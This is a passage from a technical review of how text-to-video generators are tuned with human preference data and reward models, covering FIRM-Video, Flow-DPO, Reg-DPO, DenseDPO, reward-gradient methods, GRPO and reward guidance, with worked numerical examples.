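The rubric helped more after training. With only 480 training pairs, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same pairs without a rubric. RewardVerse is still well behind VideoReward on visual quality in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues (correct on 66 percent of decided pairs, against 76 percent). VideoReward has an advantage there because the same team collected its training data and the benchmark.

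### FIRM-Video: checking before scoring

An analysis can sound convincing and still have little to do with the score. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore build their training data by having models check a list of specific points, using a formula to turn the answers into a score, and only then having a model write the explanation. The researchers separately score instruction following, world coherence (whether objects and movements make physical sense) and perceptual quality.

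For instruction following, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and rates each one's importance from 1 to 5. A second model answers them from the video's frames and counts anything it can't verify as a "no". The score is the total importance of the questions answered "yes" divided by the total importance of all the questions. Suppose the questions for the jogging prompt cover the woman, the jogging, the beach, the sunset and the dog, with importance 5, 5, 3, 3 and 4. Clip A fails only the dog question, so it gets 16 of 20 points, or 0.80. Fixed thresholds convert this to a 3 out of 5. A 5 requires every item to be present.

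World coherence needs a different list, because prompts don't mention faults such as a melting hand. One model describes the video without access to the prompt and lists the objects and actions in it. Another writes questions about possible faults in each, using the prompt only to avoid counting intended fantasy as a fault. The formula calculates the share of fault-free answers for each object or action, then averages these shares, weighted by importance, so a crowded scene doesn't lose points merely for having more to check.

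One answer can change the rating substantially. Suppose the list for clip A contains the woman, her jogging and the waves, weighted 5, 5 and 1.5, with two questions about each. If the checker flags her stride as unnatural but physically possible, the score is 0.78 and the rating is 4. If it also flags the stride as physically implausible, the score is 0.57 and the rating drops to 2.

The method for perceptual quality is simpler. A model goes through a fixed, human-written list of common defects and directly writes an explanation and a score.

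Zhang and colleagues ran this on 29,348 videos from more than 20 generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, and got 88,044 training examples. The videos come from human preference datasets, but models assigned the scores in these examples. FIRM-Video therefore learns human preferences only indirectly, through the checks its designers wrote and the thresholds they set.

Running several large models on every video takes a lot of compute, so eight-billion-parameter models were trained to produce the explanation and the score in one step from eight frames. These smaller models imitate explanations produced using a checklist, but they don't work through the checklist themselves when they score a new video, so their explanations may not match how they reach a score.

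To test the models, experts rated 250 other videos on all three qualities. The better of the two trained models was off by 0.78 points on average, down from 1.33 before training. GPT-5 was off by 1.08 and the full checking process by 0.73. That trained model gave the exact human score 42 percent of the time and came within one point 84 percent of the time. The largest gain was on world coherence, where the average error fell from 1.79 to 0.86.

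For a reward model, though, ranking videos correctly matters more than giving each one the right score, and the ranking results are less striking. Training raised the model's rank correlation with the experts on world coherence from 0.29 to 0.53, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.54 without this training. On each of the other two qualities, one of the proprietary models also ranked videos better than FIRM-Video. Much of FIRM-Video's advantage over these models comes from using the five-point scale more as the experts do.

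FIRM-Video is still useful for choosing between videos. When it picked the best of eight clips from the generator Wan 2.1, the total VBench score was 82.4, compared with 81.6 for VideoScore2 and 80.4 for a random pick. However, Zhang and colleagues chose clips separately for each quality that VBench tests, so no single set of clips achieved that total. The score for amount of motion fell slightly, from 62.5 to 59.7. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used FIRM-Video to train a generator.

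The published examples suggest a risk in training a generator on FIRM-Video's scores. FIRM-Video describes one clip of a man in front of a huge mountain as having "no discernible movement from the person or any other element", yet gives it 5 out of 5 on all three qualities. The scores are fair under the rules, because the prompt only asked for a man standing there. But training on such scores would do little to encourage movement unless the prompt demanded it. VideoReward's instructions call for a low motion score when a video is largely static.

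### What one total hides

Training a generator usually requires a single number per video, so developers combine the separate scores. This can hide a failure on one quality, as another of FIRM-Video's examples shows. The prompt describes turmeric powder going into a glass of hot milk, with steam rising from it. The clip is sharp and physically plausible but has no powder and no steam, so it gets 2 for instruction following and 5 for each of the other qualities. Its average is 4, the same as for a clip that scores 4 on every quality, even though the turmeric clip would be useless in a recipe video.

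VideoReward's equally weighted total has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues normalise the three scores on a validation set before averaging them. If they divide each score by its spread, as is usual, then how much each quality counts in the total depends on which videos are in that set. If those videos differ greatly in sharpness but only slightly in motion, a small improvement in motion would count as much as a large one in sharpness.

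A single score also doesn't show disagreement, since a middling score can mean that everyone found a clip mediocre or that half of the viewers loved it. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep this information by predicting a probability distribution over several quality scores. Each video in its data has four ratings on each of nine qualities. But where the annotators disagree too much, a model trained on the high-agreement videos replaces their ratings with its own estimate. The training target for every video is a single value, and the loss measures how far the predicted distribution lies from it, so the loss is lowest when the distribution has no spread. To learn how much people disagree, the reward model would need the four individual ratings as its target.

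## How can a generator learn from a fixed set of compared videos?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Researchers developed it for language models in 2023 and soon adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO. Liu and colleagues then extended it to flow models as Flow-DPO.

### From rewards to prediction errors

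Ideal preference tuning, as described earlier, multiplies the reference model's probability for each video by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x_0,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid y)}+\beta\log Z(y)$$

where $Z(y)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $y$ add up to 1. Any tuned generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for videos that it makes more often than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(y)$ cancels when both videos have the same prompt. For a preferred video $w$ and a rejected video $l$, the loss becomes

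$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(l\mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(l\mid y)}\right)$$

A flow model can't easily calculate the probability of a particular video. Diffusion-DPO uses prediction error as a stand-in, assuming that a generator gives a high probability to videos whose noise it predicts well. Flow-DPO does the same with the squared error in the predicted velocity.

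In each training step, the procedure picks a pair and a random noise level $t$, and mixes noise into both videos. The generator in training and a frozen copy of the reference model each predict the two velocities, which gives four errors. If $e_\theta$ is the tuned generator's error and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{FD}=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\Big]\right)$$

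The loss falls when the error on the preferred video, measured against the reference model's, drops further than the error on the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model's error is 1.00 on both videos. Tuning starts from a copy of that model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the tuned model's errors are 0.90 on the preferred video and 1.05 on the rejected one. The bracket is now −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, and with $\beta=10$ the loss falls to 0.39.

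Errors of 1.10 and 1.25 would also give 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, and therefore the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. With these errors, the generator has become worse at modelling both videos, including the one people preferred.

$\beta$ determines how large that difference must be to bring the loss close to zero. If the bracket is −0.02, the loss is still 0.64 with $\beta=10$, but below 0.01 with $\beta=500$, the value Liu and colleagues used. A large $\beta$ therefore limits tuning in DPO, because a small change is enough to make the loss very low.

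### Imitating the winners

A simpler method, supervised tuning on winners, discards the rejected videos and continues ordinary training on the preferred ones. With the earlier jogging clips, the generator would be trained on clip B but not on clip A.

Reward-weighted regression, which Liu and colleagues call Flow-RWR in their version for flow models, keeps all the videos but gives more weight to those with high scores:

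$$\mathcal{L}_{RWR}=\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0,y))\,\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2\big]$$

Weighting each training video by $\exp(r)$ also follows from the ideal solution. If the videos come from the reference model, the weighted collection resembles what the ideal tuned generator would produce (with $\beta$ absorbed into the score). A video that scores 1 gets a weight of 2.72 and one that scores −1 gets 0.37, so the first counts about seven times as much. Because every weight is positive, the generator still learns to imitate the worst video a little, whereas DPO pushes it away from rejected videos.

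### Why β became a constant

Diffusion-DPO measures errors in the predicted noise, and flow models predict velocity. The noise in a mixture equals $x_t+(1-t)v$, so a mistake in the velocity becomes a mistake $(1-t)$ times as large in the noise. Squaring it gives a factor of $(1-t)^2$, and a direct translation of Diffusion-DPO therefore replaces $\beta$ with

$$\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$$

With $\beta=500$, this is 405 at $t=0.1$, 5 at $t=0.9$ and zero at pure noise. The generator is therefore least tied to the reference model at the noisiest steps, where Chefer and colleagues found that coarse motion takes shape.

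Liu and colleagues found that this schedule led to reward hacking and visual artefacts, and replaced it with a constant $\beta$. They suggest that the schedule may let the generator overfit at high noise levels, or may make training uneven because the same weights serve every noise level. In ablations, experiments that change one design choice at a time, the constant version did better on text alignment at each of several values of $\beta$. That is a good reason to prefer a constant for their one-billion-parameter generator, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

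How to treat different noise levels remains unsettled. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-APO*, combine five noise levels in each update and draw four of them from the noisiest fifth of the range, partly because they found training at low noise erratic. This puts the emphasis back on the noisy steps, but it doesn't contradict the use of a constant $\beta$, since how often to train at a noise level is a separate choice from how closely to follow the reference model there.

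### How Flow-DPO compared

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues relabelled the training pairs using the average of VideoReward's three scores. VideoReward also computed the win rates, so the labels and the test follow the same standard. This makes the comparison between training methods fair, but the win rates don't measure how much people liked the videos.

The table shows the total score on VBench and the win rates, in percent, on prompts from VideoGen-Eval, a third-party collection.

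| Method | VBench total | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 83.19 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Supervised tuning on winners | 82.31 | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 |
| Flow-RWR | 82.27 | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 |
| Flow-DPO, scheduled β | 80.90 | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 83.41 | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 |

Only Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$ improved all three qualities (looks, motion and match to the prompt). The version with a scheduled $\beta$ did even better on motion, but in most comparisons its videos matched the prompt less well than the original generator's. The winner of each pair was the video with the higher average score, so a video could win on looks and motion despite missing part of the prompt.

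Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the drop in text alignment is a poor example because VideoReward's scores showed the drop. The conflicting results from VideoReward and VBench on visual quality are a better sign. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward gave the scheduled version's videos the higher visual score in 88 percent of comparisons, yet VBench's quality score fell from 84.4 to 81.5.

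VideoReward and VBench also give conflicting results for the constant version, though the conflict is milder. VideoReward scored its visual quality higher in 93 percent of comparisons on those prompts, while its VBench quality score barely changed, from 84.4 to 84.2. The constant version's slightly higher VBench total comes entirely from matching the prompts better.

A second experiment used labels for text alignment alone. On difficult prompts, such as a lion and a zebra playing soccer, constant Flow-DPO won 85 percent of comparisons on text alignment, scheduled Flow-DPO 72 percent, Flow-RWR 66 percent and supervised tuning 65 percent. The scheduled version could therefore learn text alignment when the labels did not also cover the other two qualities. This suggests that the schedule does most harm when different qualities compete.

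People also compared videos from the original generator with videos from the version tuned with constant Flow-DPO, using VideoGen-Eval prompts. Liu and colleagues report that the comparison confirmed the automatic results. It supports the claim that tuning improved the videos, but it didn't include the other training methods, so the ranking of the methods still depends on VideoReward.

Flow-DPO training also has to stop early. Liu and colleagues found that too much training severely damaged video quality, even as particular scores improved. They therefore went through the data once and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Training all the weights sometimes made the generator collapse.

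### Do the rejected videos help?

Other studies give less clear support for using both videos in a pair. *Towards General Preference Alignment*, a 2026 paper on image generators, argues that training only on preferred images wastes information. In its experiments, however, supervised tuning on a fixed dataset had a higher win rate than DPO on the same kind of data on four of five measures, one of them by only 0.1 points. DPO did clearly better only when it used fresh pairs from the generator itself. The paper notes that the preferred images in the fixed dataset were generally better than those the generator produced during training, which makes imitating them attractive.

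Fine-tuning on only the winning videos probably works well when they are much better than the generator's own output. If the winners come from the generator itself, imitating them can teach it little new, and the contrast with the losing videos matters more.

### Keeping the winner in view

The pattern in the worked example, where both errors rise while the loss falls, also occurs in practice. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) tracked the errors while training a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 to turn images into videos. With plain DPO, the loss dropped sharply while the errors on winners and losers both rose well above the reference model's. As training continued, the videos developed a grid-like blur.

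Part of the reason is that the training signal fades quickly. Its strength is proportional to $\beta(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the probability the loss assigns to the correct winner. Once the gap between the errors is wide enough, this is almost zero, and nothing pulls the generator back to the preferred video. Du and colleagues therefore add the ordinary supervised loss on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{DPO}+r\,\|v^w-v_\theta(x_t^w,t)\|^2$$

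Here $r$ is a weight, not a reward. In the example, the new term adds $0.90r$ in the good case and $1.10r$ in the bad one, so the two cases no longer have the same loss. Du and colleagues tried fixed weights from 25 to 500 and weights that vary with the strength of the DPO signal. Small weights weren't enough, and the benefit levelled off once the added term was about as strong as the DPO signal, so they chose a weight that makes the two equally strong.

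Human raters compared the results on 495 test cases about human activity. They preferred Reg-DPO's video quality to plain DPO's in 262 cases, preferred plain DPO's in 129, and judged the rest equal. Despite its instability, plain DPO still improved on the original generator, winning 278 comparisons and losing 141. Supervised tuning alone reduced VBench's score for amount of motion from 52 to 47, while Reg-DPO raised it to 54.

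*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) uses a more selective correction, adding a penalty only when the tuned generator's error on the preferred clip is higher than the reference model's. If the reference model's error were 1.00, an error of 0.90 would add no penalty, and an error of 1.10 would be penalised for the excess 0.10. This protects what the generator already does well without training it to imitate every preferred clip.

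### Pairs from automatic ranking

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used automatic scores instead of human judgements to compare videos. The generator made four videos for each of 10,000 human-written prompts. Each video was scored with OmniScore, which combines automatic measures of image quality, consistency over time, motion and match with the prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring videos for each prompt became a pair. Pairs with unusual scores, which tend to show a clearer difference, counted more in training.

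The VBench total for the generator VideoCrafter2 rose from 80.4 to 81.9, while supervised tuning on the winners lowered it to 78.8. But OmniScore, the training signal, is modelled on VBench, so the test is close to what the training rewarded. PickScore, an image reward model trained on human preferences, gave the same average before and after. The VBench gain came mainly from following prompts more closely, for instance by showing several objects in the right positions. The score for amount of motion fell from 42.5 to 32.6, and smoothness fell too.

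The design choices that produced the gain are hard to identify because the VBench scores for using two, three or four videos per prompt are identical, to two decimal places, to those for three strengths of re-weighting. One set is presumably a copying error.

### Real videos as winners

All four videos for a prompt may be bad. If each shows a tangled handshake, choosing the best one teaches the generator little about how hands meet. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses real footage as the winner. Its dataset has about 5,000 real clips of everyday actions. A model captioned each clip, and CogVideoX-5B generated three losing videos from each caption. The reference model also changes slowly during training. At each update, its new weights are a mix of 99.6 percent its old weights and 0.4 percent the tuned generator's.

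In a user study, people ranked the outputs of five methods, and Cheng and colleagues converted the rankings into scores. For overall quality, RealDPO scored 73, the original generator 66 and supervised tuning 58. The method from VideoAlign, the project behind Flow-DPO, scored 61, lower than the original generator. Cheng and colleagues call these scores win rates, but they are better read as ranking points, because they average 65 across the five methods and head-to-head win rates would average 50. The test used the kind of human action that RealDPO had trained on, so VideoAlign's poor result may not carry over to other prompts.

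Du and colleagues also used real videos as the winners, and compared this with training on human-labelled pairs. Annotators took about ten days to judge 9,788 pairs of generated videos, and only 10.9 percent of the pairs had both a clear difference and a good winner. Human raters preferred the generator trained on real winners in 217 cases and the one trained on annotated pairs in 95.

Using real footage as the winner makes labels easy to get, but the labels no longer record what people like. Training assumes that the real clip is always better, even if it is dull or badly framed. A generator might also learn to separate winners from losers by something irrelevant, such as camera noise. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, saw signs of this when they made the two videos in a pair by slightly different procedures. The loss soon became very low, but the videos didn't improve. The researchers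 suspect that the generator had learned to recognise the procedures. The human ratings of RealDPO and Reg-DPO suggest that such shortcuts don't remove the benefit of using real clips as winners, though they could reduce it.

### A label for every second

Wu, Kag and colleagues wanted to correct annotators' bias towards clips with little movement, which also appears in VisionReward's data. After plain DPO on labels with this bias, the VBench score for amount of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on prompts about dynamic human actions.

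Their solution is to make both clips from the same real video. They mix two copies of it with different noise, until noise makes up 65 to 80 percent of each mixture, and have the generator turn both mixtures back into videos. The results differ in details such as hands and faces but share the original's overall movement, so an annotator can no longer favour the calmer clip.

This alone made the videos less static, but visual quality and text alignment were worse than with plain DPO. The two videos in a pair share many regions that look like real footage. Wu, Kag and colleagues argue that in these regions the push away from the loser tends to outweigh the pull towards the winner, so the generator partly "unlearns" what real videos look like.

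Annotators therefore judged each second separately. Suppose jogging clip A has a deformed foot in second 2, and jogging clip B has a dog that melts in second 4. If annotators gave the pair a single label, they would have to ignore one fault or call a tie. Separate labels favour clip B in second 2 and clip A in second 4. More than 60 percent of the pairs contained such a reversal. The loss adds up the differences in error over the segments, and each segment's label sets the sign of its difference.

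With 10,000 labelled pairs instead of the 30,000 used for plain DPO, DenseDPO kept its motion score at 84.7 and matched plain DPO on the other main qualities. Human raters also saw more motion in DenseDPO's videos than in plain DPO's, and otherwise similar quality. Labelling each second takes longer, so annotating both sets took about the same time. When the researchers merged each pair's segment labels into one majority vote, most of the advantage disappeared, which is good evidence that the detail in the labels matters and not just the annotators' greater care.

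Shorter segments also made automatic labelling more accurate. Labels from OpenAI's o3 model matched human choices on 53 percent of decided pairs when it compared whole five-second videos, and on 71 percent when it compared them second by second and the majority label was used. VideoReward's accuracy on the same videos was 60 percent, well below its accuracy on pairs from different generators. A generator trained on o3's segment labels performed nearly as well as one trained on human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos.

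### When the pairs fall behind

Preference data can become outdated even within a single training run, because the generator may stop making the mistakes in the rejected videos and start making new ones that none of the pairs contain. In the image experiments of *Towards General Preference Alignment*, DPO on a fixed dataset had win rates 3 to 19 points lower than DPO on newly generated pairs, depending on the measure. The gap may be a different size for video.

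Zhu and colleagues combine the two sources by pairing, in one stage of training, a labelled video from the dataset with a new one from the current generator. If people preferred the old video, the new one automatically counts as the loser. If they rejected it, the new one counts as the winner. This makes more use of each human label, but nobody has compared the two videos. As the generator improves, it will sometimes make a better video than the old winner, but the new video will still count as the loser and training will steer the generator away from it.

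## How can reward scores steer new videos as they are generated?

A fixed set of preference pairs goes out of date as the generator changes. Developers can instead make new videos with the current generator and score each one with a reward model. They can then calculate how each of the generator's weights affected the score and adjust the weights to raise it, compare several videos for the same prompt and train the generator to favour the better ones, or leave the weights unchanged and adjust each video as it is generated.

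### Tracing a score back to the weights

A reward model is a neural network, so calculus provides its gradient as well as its score. The gradient gives, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The pixels in turn depend on the generator's weights, through every denoising step and through the decoder, which turns the compressed video into frames. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, combine these links with the chain rule:

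$$\nabla_\theta R(x_0,y)=\sum_t \frac{\partial R(x_0,y)}{\partial x_t}\cdot\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised video at step $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score, generates a new video and repeats.

A reward gradient gives much richer feedback than a label on a pair. If a clip of a woman jogging is missing the dog the prompt asked for, the label used in DPO records at most that the clip lost. A reward gradient can show which pixels beside the woman would have to change to raise the text alignment score.

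The drawback is high memory use, because the computer has to store every step's intermediate results until the gradient has passed back through them. Generating the videos is also slow. In *ContentV* (2025), a report on training a video generator with limited computing power, one full generation cycle typically took tens of minutes. Its developers shortened the training clips from 125 frames to 29 and left out the KL penalty to save computation.

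### Borrowed image scores

The first methods of this kind used image reward models. When Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed *InstructVideo*, no reward model for video preferences existed, and they considered the labels needed to train one too expensive to collect. They used HPSv2, which was trained on 430,000 labelled image pairs, and assumed that people want the same things from a video frame as from a picture. HPSv2 doesn't measure movement, so they relied on the generator to keep the motion it had already learned, and used LoRA to limit how much training could change the generator.

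To save time, the method added some noise to an existing video and had the generator denoise it, instead of starting from pure noise. At a noise level of 0.6, this took 12 steps instead of 20. The method also passed the gradient back through only the last step.

Movement still became less continuous when Yuan and colleagues rewarded frames densely. They then divided each 16-frame clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each, but this led to twitching shapes and flickering colours. Their final version gives frame $g$ of an $F$-frame clip the weight $e^{-|g-F/2|}$. The middle frame has a weight of 1, the frames next to it 0.37, and those four places away 0.02. The reward therefore comes almost entirely from one or two frames near the middle, which suggests that the image score was safest when applied to very little of the video.

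VADER, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, also sends the gradient through only one denoising step and decodes a random selection of frames. It can train on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. On prompts it had not trained on, an automatic aesthetic score rose from 4.5 to 7.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, while DPO and an older reinforcement learning method left it almost unchanged. This comparison mainly shows how quickly training on a score's gradient raises that score. In a small study with 100 responses per question, people preferred VADER's videos to the original generator's 79 percent of the time for quality and 61 percent for match with the prompt.

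Prabhudesai and colleagues tried many other scores, including one from a model that classifies actions. For "a person eating donuts", the classifier often mislabelled the original clips as baking cookies. After training, the generator made the face more prominent and added colours and sprinkles to the donut. These changes made the donut easier to tell from a cookie but did not necessarily show someone eating it.

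*T2V-Turbo* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained a consistency model, which estimates the finished video directly from any noisy state, so the reward gradient passes through only one step instead of a long chain. Training combined the usual loss for such a model with an image reward on six random frames and a second reward from a model that compares the whole clip with its prompt.

With four steps, the reward-trained version of VideoCrafter2 had a VBench total of 81.0, compared with 74.0 for a consistency model trained without rewards and 80.4 for the original generator. Most of the gain from rewards therefore made up for quality that the faster model had lost. The videos also had more motion than the original generator's (49 against 43), so the image reward did not make them more static. In a test with 700 prompts, human evaluators preferred the four-step videos to the original generator's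 50-step ones.

Large commercial systems also use reward gradients. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a method that directly predicts the clean video at a point where the reward model can assess it properly, then maximises the reward score. ByteDance found this more effective than DPO or GRPO in its own comparisons. It also alternated between training the generator and training the reward models, which should help the reward models detect new kinds of errors as they arise.

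### Scoring unfinished videos

A latent reward model scores the compressed video without decoding it, even while the video still contains noise. This saves memory and allows feedback on the early generation steps, where coarse motion takes shape. Ordinary reward models are unsuitable for scoring unfinished videos. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) decoded such videos and scored them with VideoReward, and the motion scores fluctuated widely.

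Mi and colleagues built their reward model from the first eight layers of Wan 2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, because video generators already process noisy compressed video. They added a small network that turns the layers' output into one score. Annotators had labelled the motion in about 24,000 generated videos, mostly portraits, as pass or fail. During training, each video received a random amount of noise but kept its label.

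On held-out videos, the model matched the annotators' labels 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for VideoReward. The test favours the new model, since its training videos came from the same generator and were labelled by the same annotators. Surprisingly, accuracy was about as high on videos that were 80 to 100 percent noise as on nearly clean ones. Motion quality may be largely settled that early in generation. But the model also receives the prompt, and some prompts probably lead to bad motion more often than others, so it may be partly predicting which prompts are difficult.

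Mi and colleagues train the generator with a method called process reward feedback learning (PRFL). They pick a random point in the denoising process and run the generator up to it without storing intermediate results. They then take one more step, score the unfinished video and send the gradient back through that step alone. PRFL handled all 81 frames of a clip in 67 GB of memory, while the ordinary method ran out of memory unless it decoded only the first frame. PRFL took 51 seconds per training step, compared with 72 for the first-frame version.

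PRFL alternates these updates with supervised tuning on real videos, so the fairest comparison is with supervised tuning alone. On standard test prompts, the score for correct human anatomy was 74 for the original generator, 85 after supervised tuning and 90 after PRFL. The score for amount of motion fell from 68 to 63 after supervised tuning but rose to 76 after PRFL. Supervised tuning therefore accounts for much of the improvement in anatomy but none of the added movement. Thirty people also preferred PRFL's videos to those from three other training methods, though the study used only 25 prompts.

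Training on only the early steps lowered the VBench score for amount of motion from 68 to 49, while training on only the middle third raised it to 76, as high as training on all steps. Training can also collapse in a way specific to latent reward models.

### Comparing videos within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs only the score, not its gradient, so developers can score videos with any program that returns a number, including a reward model that writes an analysis before giving its score. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on GRPO for flow models since mid-2025.

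The generator makes a group of $G$ videos for one prompt, and the reward model scores them. Each video's advantage is its distance from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four jogging clips score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two clips more likely and the first two less likely. The model changes most in response to the best and worst clips.

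Only the relative differences between scores matter, so scores of 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.503 give exactly the same advantages, although such small gaps may be just noise in the reward model. If none of the four clips contains the dog, the best one still gets an advantage of 1.34.

GRPO also requires a change to how a flow model generates videos. A flow model starts from random noise, and that noise determines every later step. Different starting noise still gives different videos to compare, but reinforcement learning works by raising the probability of the steps that led to a good result, which it can't do when those steps are fixed.

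Developers therefore add a little noise at each step and adjust the velocity to compensate, so that in theory the overall distribution of videos stays the same. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve centred on the value the generator predicts. Suppose that for one number in the video the centre is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the draw is 0.58. If the finished video scores well, training moves the centre towards 0.58. Once the centre reaches 0.54, the same draw is 1.27 times as likely as before. GRPO multiplies this ratio, $\rho$, by the advantage and sets a limit on it:

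$$\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

Training maximises this quantity. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good video contributes nothing more once its ratio exceeds 1.2, so one high-scoring video can't change the generator too much in a single update.

### Which steps and regions deserve the credit?

Standard GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. If a clip of someone walking on sand outscores the others because the stride looks natural, training also reinforces the late steps that produced the sand's texture, even though the stride took shape early.

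One solution is to let several videos share their first steps and then branch, so that any difference in score comes from the steps after the split. According to Liu, He and Li, one version, BranchGRPO, improved alignment by 16 percent over the earlier DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55 percent. Another method adds noise at only one randomly chosen step. A third, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished picture at each step and credits that step with the change in score. DenseGRPO did well on image benchmarks, but it may be harder to use for video if reward models score early predictions as erratically as Mi and colleagues found.

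Standard GRPO also gives every part of the picture the same advantage. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) directs more of each update to the regions that affected the score. A language model turns the prompt into five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog is running beside the woman. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then receives the video and the questions, and the reward is the average log-probability it assigns to the correct answers.

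The gradient of each answer's score shows which regions of the video affect that score most. Wang, Qian and colleagues keep only the size of the gradient, smooth it over blocks of 3 × 3 patches and use it to weight the GRPO update. The gradient never reaches the generator, which avoids the memory problem described earlier.

HunyuanVideo-1.5, Tencent's open generator, was trained in groups of four videos on 64 graphics processors. The table shows the overall VBench-2.0 score for different ways of distributing the update.

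| Distribution of the update | VBench-2.0 overall |
|---|---|
| No training (original generator) | 54.09 |
| Evenly, as in standard GRPO | 54.54 |
| By frame | 56.47 |
| By region, without smoothing | 55.10 |
| By region, smoothed over 3 × 3 patches | 57.69 |
| The same 3 × 3 weights, shuffled | 53.70 |
| By region, from general image features | 55.48 |

Standard GRPO hardly improved on the original generator, so nearly all of the gain came from directing the update. Shuffling the weights removed the gain, which is good evidence that their location matters. However, the weights were shuffled before smoothing, which also made them more even. Weights based on general image features, which don't depend on the questions, gave less than a third of the gain.

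In a blind study with 200 prompts, eight annotators judged how well videos matched their prompts. They preferred the new method to standard GRPO in 36 percent of comparisons, preferred standard GRPO in 23 percent and called 40 percent ties. They preferred the new method to the original generator in 31 percent of comparisons, preferred the original in 19 percent and called 50 percent ties. The improvement is modest, since annotators often saw no difference.

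The method still can't reward one part of a clip and penalise another. All five questions share the clip's advantage, so if a clip without a dog beats its group's average, training also reinforces the region where the dog is missing. The results also depend heavily on the model that answers the questions. With a version of Qwen3.5 about a tenth of the size, the overall score fell to 51.85, well below the original generator's.

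### Guidance without training

The last method leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A simple version generates several videos and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the best-of-eight test of FIRM-Video. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-DPO, instead adjust a single video at each denoising step. Their method, Flow-NRG (noisy reward guidance), shifts the velocity $v_t$ by the gradient of the reward:

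$$\tilde v_t(x_t\mid y)=v_t(x_t\mid y)-w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t,y)$$

The generator steps against the velocity, so subtracting the gradient from the velocity moves the video towards a higher score. $w$ sets the guidance strength, and Liu and colleagues used 100. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ equals 9 at $t=0.9$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0.11 at $t=0.1$, so for a gradient of the same size, guidance is strongest early in generation. The fraction is undefined at $t=1$, so they skip guidance at the first step.

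In theory, this shift produces the same distribution as ideal preference tuning, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. The shift requires a reward model that works on noisy videos. Liu and colleagues trained one from a few early layers of their generator. They added the same noise to both videos in each pair and assumed that people's preference would still hold. This assumption is weakest near pure noise, where a missing dog may be impossible to detect.

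Users can choose how much each quality counts for every new video. The table shows the percentage of guided videos that VideoReward scored above their unguided counterparts.

| Weights (visual : motion : text) | 0 : 0 : 1 | 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60.56 | 66.50 | 68.94 | 86.43 |
| Motion quality | 46.48 | 63.73 | 67.59 | 93.23 |
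| Text alignment | 70.42 | 60.86 | 53.28 | 26.65 |

The first and last settings show the trade-off described earlier between motion and text alignment, but the two in between improved all three qualities. Giving motion a weight of just 0.1 raised the win rate for motion from 46 to 64 percent, so users may need to experiment to find a good balance.

On the same prompts, Flow-DPO did better than either balanced setting on all three qualities. Guidance also takes more computation per video, because the generator has to calculate a reward gradient at nearly every step. Guidance is therefore most useful when users want different things, or when retraining isn't possible.

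*Euphonium* (2026) combines guidance with GRPO. During training, it adds the gradient of a latent reward model to the generation process, so that the groups GRPO learns from contain better videos. Liu, He and Li report that training converged 1.66 times as fast on video.

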